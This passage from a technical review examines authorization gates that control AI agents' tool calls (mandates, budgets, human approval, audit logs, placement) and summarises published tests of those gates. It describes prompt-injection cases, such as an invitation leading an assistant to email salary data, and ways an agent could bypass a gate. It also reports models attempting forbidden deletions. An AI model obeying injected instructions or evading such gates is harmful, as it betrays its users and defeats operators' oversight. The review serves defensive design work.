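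FluidZero checks the budget first because that check takes the least work. The gate reserves the highest possible cost immediately, so it doesn't rely on a running total that two requests could read at once. This suits a budget for model tokens, since the gate can estimate the maximum in advance. The amount of a purchase, however, depends on arguments that the gate hasn't checked yet. Suppose $720 is available and the agent tries to place a $700 order with an unlisted supplier. A budget-first gate would reserve $700 until the mandate check failed, and it would refuse any legitimate order above $20 that arrived in between. For purchases, it is better to check the mandate before reserving the money. The gate can still start by checking whether any budget remains.

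When a run starts, FluidZero also fixes the list of tools and the arguments each tool accepts. If an outside server later adds a tool or changes one, the gate refuses calls to it until someone starts a new run. An agent therefore can't use a tool that has changed since the operator approved it.

### OAP's algorithm and its approval flag

Uchibeke sets out OAP's decision algorithm line by line. Given a tool call, a passport and a set of policies, it works as follows.

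1. If the passport isn't active, deny.
2. If the passport doesn't list the capability that the call needs, deny.
3. Find the policy for that capability. If there isn't one, deny.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the policy's minimum, deny.
5. Compare the call's arguments with each rule in the policy. If the call breaks a rule, deny.
6. If the passport's approval flag is on, escalate to a person.
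7. Otherwise, allow.

Every path ends in a decision and a signed record. None of the steps uses a language model, a clock or a running total, so an auditor with the same call, passport and policies can rerun the algorithm and get the same decision. The disadvantage is that something else has to mark the passport inactive when it expires and keep track of spending.

Step 6 is the weakest part because the flag is set on the passport rather than on each call, so it holds either every permitted call or none. The purchasing agent would need approval to search the catalogue if the flag were on, and the $480 cabinet would go through without review if it were off. Uchibeke's table of assurance levels gives "human-in-the-loop for high-risk" as an example requirement for L3, but the algorithm has no step that determines whether a call is high-risk.

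The algorithm also cannot take account of an approval. If the office manager approves the cabinet and the gate runs the algorithm again, the flag is still on, so the algorithm escalates again. Turning the flag off would release the cabinet, but it would also remove review from every later call. OAP needs a rule that turns on review for particular calls, and an approval record that step 6 can check.

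In March 2026, the reference version of OAP didn't implement escalation, so operators who needed human approval had to build it into their own applications. Anyone who adopts a later release should test escalation before relying on it.

### Whether a held call should keep its budget

The gate should normally reserve the money while a call waits. Otherwise it may have to refuse a call that the reviewer has approved. Suppose the gate holds the order for the $480 cabinet without reserving the money, and the agent spends $400 on chairs in the meantime. By the time the office manager approves the cabinet, only $320 is left. The gate must refuse the order, even though nobody decided that the chairs should take priority.

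Microsoft's draft specification has this problem because it puts approval before the budget check. Under the specification, a "pending" answer blocks the call, just as "denied" does, so the agent has to try again later unless the approval function itself waits for the reviewer. The company's guide puts the budget check first, but with that order each attempt could use up another call from the agent's budget. The combined algorithm avoids this by saving the held call and its single reservation.

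Reservations tie up money that other orders could use. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer who received 18 held calls an hour had nine waiting or under review on average. At $300 each, those nine calls would tie up $2,700 of the firm's budget. The time limit on review keeps this amount from growing indefinitely, and an operator could also cap the share of a budget that held calls may reserve. If approval takes days, as it might for a committee, it makes more sense to reserve the money at approval and warn the reviewers that the balance may change.

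The gate should treat uses of the mandate the same way. Assay's store can't give a use back, because it counts a use only when the call is about to run. If a gate counted the use before review, a rejected call would use up a single-use mandate without running. The store therefore needs to count reserved uses separately from completed ones.

### When the principal revokes the mandate after approval

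The gate should refuse the call. An approval means a reviewer accepts one particular call under an existing mandate. It doesn't replace the mandate, and the revocation is the principal's more recent decision. If the office manager still wants the cabinet after revoking the agent's general authority, she can issue a mandate for that one order.

Some published designs leave a gap between checking for a revocation and counting the use. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* checks for a revocation when it verifies the mandate, then counts the use in a separate transaction without checking again. Without human review, the gap may last only milliseconds, but it could last an hour if an operator adds a review between the two steps. Moving the revocation check into the transaction that counts the use closes the gap.

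FluidZero's gate uses the policy that was in force when the run began, so editing the policy affects only later runs. This helps auditors, because nobody can make a past run look compliant by loosening a rule afterwards. But it also means a firm can't restrict a run already under way by tightening its policy. FluidZero partly makes up for this by rechecking the agent's connection to the outside service just before using the credential. If the connection has changed or its owner has left, the gate refuses the call, even in the middle of a run. Other gates can also fix their general rules when a run begins, but they should always check for revocations at the time of each call.

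If the agent drops to a tier that forbids purchases during the wait, the gate should refuse the order. If the new tier only requires review, the existing approval is enough, because a person has already reviewed the call.

### Whether a reviewer can approve a call outside the mandate

As with the order from an unlisted supplier, a reviewer should not be able to approve a call that the mandate doesn't cover. Otherwise the log would show an approved order that the mandate didn't cover.

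FluidZero applies a similar limit to its trust tier, which depends on where a job came from. An agent working on a code change submitted from someone else's copy of a project may read but not write, and no approval can override this. Only the owner of a personal account can approve its use, and an administrator can neither approve nor reject the request on the owner's behalf.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) likewise treats signed mandates and approval of individual actions as separate features. Its records link each action to the agent's credential and to the person who authorised it.

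In the design of Surapani and colleagues, a user who sees that the gate has denied a call may approve it once, narrow its scope or confirm the denial. Approving the call once is consistent with the rule because the user in this design is also the principal and can grant more authority. The gate should turn that approval into a new mandate, bound to the exact call, for a single use within a few minutes. The principal still only has to tap a button, and the log shows where the new authority came from. The new call then goes through the algorithm from the start, because a larger mandate doesn't change the agent's tier or budget.

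This rule can cause delays when the principal is away. The firm can prepare by naming a deputy who may issue mandates. The deputy signs with their own key, so nobody has to give a reviewer the principal's authority.

### Failing closed

Microsoft's draft specification requires every component to fail closed and lists what each one must do when it breaks. If the rate limiter fails, for example, it reports that the agent has reached its limit. If the gateway has no way to ask for approval, it refuses every call that needs approval.

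Two entries in the list don't fit the rule. One component looks up known security flaws in the software behind each tool. If it can't reach the public database, it logs the error and returns an empty list, which is the same result it gives for software with no known flaws. Another component compares tool definitions with a saved baseline. If the comparison fails, it saves the current definitions as the new baseline and reports no change. In these cases, both should return "unknown", which the gate can treat as a failed check.

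OAP denies calls when its authorisation service is down, but operators can switch it to allow them during development or migration. The log records the override, but that doesn't stop an unchecked purchase, so it would be safer if the live gate couldn't start with that setting.

A gate also needs a rule for when it can't write to its log. FluidZero stores each human decision and its log entry in the same transaction, so if the entry fails, the decision doesn't take effect. Step 9 of the combined algorithm does this for every call. A full disk on the log server can therefore stop all purchases, but without the log nobody could later establish what the agent bought or who had approved it.

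Failing closed is no longer possible once the call has gone out, because refusing the order then won't cancel it.

### What the decision record should contain

For the refused cabinet, a useful record would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call | Its identifier and the hash of its arguments |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, middle tier |
| Mandate | The mandate's identifier |
| Class and rule | Non-refundable purchase, which requires review |
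| Budget | $480 reserved at 13:30 and released at 14:05 |
| Review | The office manager approved at 13:50 |
| Decision | Denied at 14:05, because the principal had revoked the mandate at 14:00 |

The record needs to include both the approval and the later refusal. If it included only the refusal, the office manager might wonder whether her approval had reached the gate.

Microsoft's audit entries contain the time, agent, tool, arguments, decision, reason and approval status. They have no field for the mandate or the reviewer's identity, so an auditor could see that someone approved a call but not who. Assay's entries include the mandate's identifier, but in the draft, Assay's audit tool checks only that an allowed call has one, so an invented identifier would pass. A check that the identifier belongs to a real mandate is planned for a later version.

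The designs differ on whether to store the arguments. Microsoft's gateway keeps them in full. FluidZero keeps hashes of tool results and leaves out payloads and secrets. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a given order matches the record, but not to learn what the agent ordered. The full arguments may include addresses or patient details that most readers of the log shouldn't see. A firm could put the hash in the main log and the complete call in a store that only investigators can open.

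A record is also more convincing if nobody can alter it unnoticed. OAP signs each entry and links each agent's entries in a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone deletes or edits an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches.

FluidZero can also run without a reviewer. The gate then replaces "ask a person" with a fallback set in the policy and records both decisions. The log shows every call that would have gone to a person, which could help a firm estimate its reviewers' workload before turning review on.

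The agent also needs to know why a call was refused. OAP's refusals include a reason code and a sentence the agent can pass on, such as one saying that a recipient isn't on the user's list. FluidZero returns a tool error when arguments are badly formed, so the model can correct them and try again.

### Where to put the gate

A firm can put the gate in the agent framework (the software that runs the model and its tools), on the network between the agent and its tools, or in the tool itself. Surapani and colleagues compare six placements and find that a gate close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but has less information about the task and the reason for the call.

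| Placement | What the gate sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, the earlier steps and the proposed call | Calls that don't go through the framework |
| Network gateway | Calls from any framework on that route, with their credentials | Calls by another route, and often the user's task |
| The tool itself | The call as it arrives, whatever its route | The earlier steps, and often the person behind the credential |

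They illustrate this with an assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a stranger's request to email the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant tries to send them. A gate in the framework can refuse because it has a record that the user asked only for a summary and that the request to send the details came from an invitation. A gateway in front of the mail server receives a valid credential and an outside recipient. Unless the call also carries information about the task, the gateway has to block all outside email or let this message through. But if a sub-agent calls the mail server directly, the call bypasses the framework's gate, and only a check at the server can stop it.

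#### In the framework

In OAP, the framework calls a function before each tool call and waits for the result. The model can't bypass this function through persuasion, but the check works only if the framework calls it every time. Uchibeke acknowledges that no analysis of the algorithm can prove that the framework does so. Each framework also needs its own version of the function.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the decision to a separate machine and leaves no passwords or keys on the agent's machine. The design still depends on the agent's software to request a decision, so an attacker who fully controlled that software could skip the request, but would find no supplier's password on the agent's machine to use instead.

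#### On the network

A gateway lets a firm apply the same rules to agents built with different frameworks. It can't check tools that run on the agent's own computer, such as a command line, because those calls never cross the network. If the agent can reach the supplier's website from the command line, it can bypass the gateway, so the firm has to block every other route to the supplier.

#### At the tool

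Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, proposes a final check at the component that actually performs the action.

1. A protected service examines the proposed call, including the tool, the destination, the hash of the arguments and where the instruction came from.
2. If the call is acceptable, the service issues a signed permission for that call at that tool. The permission works once. In the draft's example, it lasts nine seconds.
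3. Just before the tool runs, its own check hashes the arguments that it has received and compares them with the permission. It also confirms that the permission is unused and unexpired, and that nobody has revoked the authority behind it.
4. The check uses up the permission and runs the tool.

The tool doesn't need to evaluate the task, because the protected service has already done so. If a call needs human review, the service should issue the permission after approval, since a nine-second permission would expire long before the reviewer answered.

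The draft describes using up the permission and running the tool as one indivisible step. That is possible for a change in a local database, but not for an order to an outside supplier. If the connection drops, the permission is used up and the firm doesn't know whether the supplier accepted the order.

Das submitted his proposal as a single-author Internet-Draft in August 2026. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. Das describes himself as an independent inventor and says he has patent applications pending on some of the concepts. The draft includes pseudocode and data formats but no test results.

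A firm usually can't add such a check to a supplier's system, but it can add one to the last component it controls. This could be a broker, a separate service that holds the supplier's password and places orders for the agent. FluidZero uses brokers for outside services, and the password never enters the agent's sandbox. For the purchasing agent, the framework or gateway could make the main decision because it has more information about the task, and the broker could run step 9 just before using the password.

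Das also suggests testing the whole arrangement by checking whether the agent can achieve the same effect by another path. For example, an operator can try to place an order from the agent's environment through the command line, a browser and a second agent. If any attempt reaches the supplier without a permission from the gate, the agent can bypass the gate too.

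## What tests of these gates have shown

Researchers have tested gates that implement parts of this design, and most report that few or no forbidden calls got through. That result means little on its own, because a gate that refused every call would do the same. The tests are more informative about how often models attempt forbidden calls, how often gates block legitimate ones, and how much work agents still get done.

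### Results that follow from the rules

Suppose a gate refuses every order above $500, and a tester sends it 1,000 orders for $600. If the code is correct and every order passes through the gate, the rule guarantees that none will go through. The test may expose a bug, but sending another 9,000 orders for $600 would add almost nothing. Somebody still has to measure how often the agent will try to place a $600 order and how often the firm will need one, because we can't work out either from the rule.

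*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) separates results that follow from its monitor's design from results that were measured. The monitor blocks every violation it recognises, so its 0% attack success rate follows from the design, provided it reads each event correctly. The paper separately reports how often the model committed the violation when nothing stopped it. The false alarm rate was also measured. The monitor raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary dialogues in each of four case studies, but 50 dialogues without a false alarm are still compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

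### A contest with a simulated banking agent

Uchibeke tested OAP in a public contest. Participants chatted with an AI banking agent and tried to persuade it to make unauthorised transfers, while OAP's gate controlled whether each transfer the agent proposed went through. The contest had five levels, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize for beating the highest.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
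| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | Restrictive |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At the lowest level, the gate had little effect. In 202 attempts the agent never proposed a transfer, and the gate allowed 581 of the 586 transfers that reached it. The other seven successes date from before the gate was fully in place. The 74.6% success rate therefore mostly measures how easily people could persuade the model, while the zero at the highest level results from the policy.

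The comparison between the levels is weak evidence. Participants chose which levels to try, and Uchibeke notes that the highest level attracted more persistent attackers. Participants also tended to rely on persuasion rather than technical attacks, and the contest covered only banking. Uchibeke's company has a stake in the result.

A bigger problem is that he describes the strict policy in two conflicting ways. In one passage it grants no capabilities and has a limit of $0, while in another it permits transfers to listed recipients within set amounts. If the policy permitted nothing, zero successes were guaranteed, as they would be with any gate that refused every call.

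The published refusal counts don't show which description is right. Under OAP's algorithm, an agent with no capabilities gets the reason "unknown capability" for every well-formed call. At the highest level, the gate refused 1,911 calls, including 150 malformed ones. It gave the reason "unknown capability" only 1,453 times across all five levels, so at least 308 of the refusals at the highest level must have had some other reason. Either the policy granted some capability at least part of the time, or the software didn't run its checks in the published order.

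Even if the policy allowed some transfers, Uchibeke reports no test with genuine customers, so we don't know how many legitimate transfers the policy would have blocked. A better contest would assign participants to policies at random, use a policy that permits ordinary banking, and include real requests. It would also include human approval, which the reference version of OAP lacked.

### Signed permissions for deleting files

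In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) measured what models attempted and whether authorised work went through. Leong gave four models a file-deletion tool and misleading material that encouraged them to use it. A check outside the model refused any deletion without a signed permission.

| Result | Kind of result |
|---|---|
| Three models attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% to 100% of trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none | Measured |
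| No deletion ran without a signed permission | True by construction |
| For the three models that attempted deletions, 97.5% to 98.2% of authorised ones ran | Measured |

Each condition had between 316 and 450 trials. Leong cautions that these figures describe the models' attempts and aren't a test of a complete system. The study first appeared in August 2026. An October revision withdrew several of its claims and warned readers not to cite the first version for its headline results.

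The attempt rates depend heavily on the circumstances. In another experiment, with 50 different prompts and 29 model endpoints, an average of 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2% of trials counted as forbidden deletions, depending on which deletion calls Leong included. Under matching conditions, one server version of GPT-4.1 made 1 deletion attempt in 126 trials, while another made 16 in 74. An operator therefore can't assume that an attempt rate from a paper applies to their own agent.

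#### The sandbox test

The October revision adds 1,350 trials in a sandbox with a real folder tree. In 750 of them, a check on incoming records rejected forged, altered or expired ones before they reached any model. In the other 600, the gate compared each proposed deletion with the signed permission, and the test software compared the files before and after.

The models tried 83 times to delete something outside a permitted folder. The gate refused every attempt, and no file outside the folder disappeared. A simpler check that looked only at the text of the file path would have allowed 34 of these deletions. A gate should therefore find out which file a path leads to before deciding. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, ZTAC, that does this and checks again at the moment of use.

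Tests are still useful when a rule guarantees the expected result, because the code may not implement the rule correctly. Leong found through testing that the gate accepted records dated in the future, and fixed the error. But only 33 of the 473 attacks in that series ran against the code. Leong had recorded the other 440 as unsuccessful without sending them to the gate, so they provide no evidence of how well it works.

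Legitimate deletions succeeded in 120 of 150 sandbox trials. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 25 of the 30 failures, mainly because the test's limit on output length cut off some of its calls. With a higher limit, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials instead of 25, which raised the total to 144 of 150. The original total could therefore lead readers to blame the gate for a problem with the test. A trial counted as a success once one authorised deletion ran, even if the agent didn't finish the cleanup.

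The most important finding is that when misleading material contained a request for a deletion inside the permitted folder, and the agent's software already held a valid permission, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The gate worked as designed, since the permission covered the call. This is the same problem as the purchasing agent ordering chairs for employees the firm is no longer hiring. With the higher output limit, the number rose to 36 of 42 because more of the unwanted calls also reached the gate intact.

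### Whether agents still finish their work

In another of Leong's experiments, attacks succeeded in 18.5% of trials with no defences and in none with every defence on. But the full set of defences also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback in more detail. Its gate, FORGE, records which messages, documents and tool results could have influenced each call. The operator writes rules in Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file.

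Uchibeke cites an earlier version of this work, *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, as raising policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The current version no longer reports that figure and has new experiments. In one, GPT-4.1-mini had a written instruction not to leak data but no gate, and it sent a top-secret file to an outsider in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent the file and still completed the legitimate version of the task every time. But five trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 45%, so confidence in the gate has to come mainly from its rules.

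#### A benchmark where the gate reduced useful work

The researchers also used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some documents contain hostile instructions. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times with GPT-4o. Every set-up in the table also repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
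|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the allowed tools for each request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, with rules about who asked for each action and where its details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, with stricter rules on the flow of information | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the call. If we leave out the attempts that FORGE blocked, its two rates fall to 0.2% and 0.3%. In the remaining cases, the harm was in the agent's final written reply, which FORGE didn't check in this test. FORGE's formal guarantee covers only actions that pass through it.

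The choice between these set-ups depends on how much a successful attack would cost. Compared with the simple tool list, FORGE's more permissive rules prevent 2.2 more successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks but lose about 11 completed tasks per 100 ordinary ones. Suppose a completed task is worth $50 and one task in 100 contains an attack. Over 10,000 tasks, the extra protection would then lose about $54,000 of completed work and prevent 2.2 successful attacks, so it is worthwhile only if each successful attack costs more than about $25,000. A firm whose agent can transfer large sums might accept that, but one whose agent books meeting rooms probably wouldn't.

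#### A benchmark where the gate helped

On τ²-Bench, FORGE instead raised task success. This benchmark simulates customer-service conversations in which agents must follow an airline's or a shop's rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations. Averaged over three models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Essentially all of the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked at least one call, where success rose by 31 percentage points.

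This is likely because breaking the airline's rules usually makes an agent fail the task anyway, and a refusal with a reason gives it a chance to correct the mistake. But in AgentDojo, the gate adds restrictions that block some legitimate tasks. The gain on τ²-Bench also varied by model. GPT-5.2's airline success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

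In a multi-agent system for assessing drug safety, agents had to register for approval before reading a government database. Without the FORGE gate, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none, because blocked agents registered and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with and without the gate.

These results also depend on the quality of the rules, because FORGE would enforce a wrong rule as written. Palumbo and colleagues can use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, but they warn that the translation may leave out or misstate a condition.

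#### Checking the call instead of the stage of work

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways to ensure that agents complete a verification step before changing any records. One design restricted what the agents could do at each stage of the task, and the other checked every attempt to change a record.

| Design | Writes before verification | Tasks completed |
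|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Restrictions by stage | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Check on every write | 0 of 467 | 49.0% |

The last row had to be zero, because the gate replaced every early write with a request to verify. In the test, agents completed about as many tasks with this gate as without one. The test used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 96 runs with the check on every write, so it could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points. But restricting the agent by stage clearly did much worse, which supports putting the gate at the tool call, at least for rules of this kind.

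### Legitimate calls blocked by mistake

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that returns "allow", "block" or "pending" for each call. It holds pending calls for a person to review on a dashboard. The gate extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns associated with known attacks, and then applies the operator's policies.

The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers compiled themselves. Both the set and the gate's patterns cover known techniques, so this result is closer to a check that the software works than to an estimate of how well it would block unfamiliar attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants.

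The test also included 500 harmless calls, of which the gate wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 2.6%. If these errors were independent, a 1.2% rate would give an agent a 70% chance of at least one false alarm over a long task with 100 harmless calls.

The six false alarms weren't independent. All were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. An agent that never writes such queries might trigger no false alarms, while a reporting agent that writes them all day could trigger one every few minutes. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the tools concerned. An operator should therefore look at which calls a gate blocks as well as how many.

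The researchers didn't measure whether agents completed their tasks or how well people reviewed the held calls. Their software waits up to five minutes for a reviewer's answer. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer who was busy only half the time would take longer than that on about 43% of held calls, so an operator would need a longer limit or more reviewers.

### How much delay the checks add

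The published delays aren't directly comparable, because each one covers a different part of the work.

| System | Median delay per call | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 0.7 ms | The check as seen from the agent's software, with 32 agents running at once |
| AEGIS | 8.3 ms | The whole check, with the gate installed locally |
| OAP on its company's server | 53 ms | Processing on the server, without the client's network round trip |
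| OAP on the user's machine | 174 ms | The whole check, without a network |

OAP is slower on the user's own machine because it starts a separate Python process for each decision, an implementation detail that could presumably be improved. On the server, a decision takes about 53 ms: 20 ms to look up the passport, 15 ms to evaluate the policy, 10 ms to sign the decision and 8 ms to handle the web request. With network time included, a user on another continent might wait two or three times as long.

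The 53 ms excludes the 9 ms that Uchibeke's server takes to write to its log, which it does after returning the decision. The combined algorithm described earlier records the decision before it releases the call, so a gate built that way would add the logging time to the call's delay. None of these figures includes the time to reserve budget.

Still, the checks are fast enough for most agents. Over a task with 50 calls, OAP's server would add about 2.7 seconds of processing. Refusals can add more time than the checks, because the model has to work out what to do next. In AgentDojo, the average run took 5.9 seconds without FORGE and 7.7 with its more permissive rules. Human review takes far longer than either. A six-minute wait for a reviewer is as long as about 6,800 checks on OAP's server.

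### What nobody seems to have tested together

No published test appears to cover a mandate, a trust tier, a budget and human review together. Podala Narasimha describes a design with approval, tiers and budgets but reports no measurements. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) puts approval and budgets in one loop and proves that an agent can't avoid an approval requirement by delegating the call. The proof is about the algorithm, so it can't show how often a tired reviewer will approve a bad call.

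Tests of the separate parts can't fill this gap. The 91% accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for Safety Sentry measures how well it chooses which calls to hold, while the experiments with reviewers started from calls that somebody had already chosen. The parts may also interfere with each other. For example, when a backlog of held calls ties up the budget, the agent may respond to the resulting refusals by proposing alternatives that also need review.

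The tests were also short. Average runs on τ²-Bench and in the drug-safety system took less than a minute and a half, and Leong's sandbox allowed at most three model calls per trial. The purchasing agent works for nine hours, long enough for a mandate to expire while a call is waiting, an agent to lose its tier, or a reviewer to get tired. Tests this short will rarely include any of these events.

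A convincing trial would run agents for whole working days, with employees as reviewers and with planted errors. It would compare the full gate with versions that each lack one check, and count the harmful calls that ran, the good calls that the gate or a reviewer refused, and the tasks the agents completed.

No such trial seems to exist, perhaps because it would take so much of reviewers' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in reviewers' catch rate from 45% to 60%, researchers would need about 170 planted errors in each group. If only 1% of held calls are planted, so that reviewers don't start expecting them, each group would have to review 17,000 calls, which would take 850 hours at 20 calls an hour. A firm that already reviews held calls could run the trial with less extra work by planting the errors in its normal queue.
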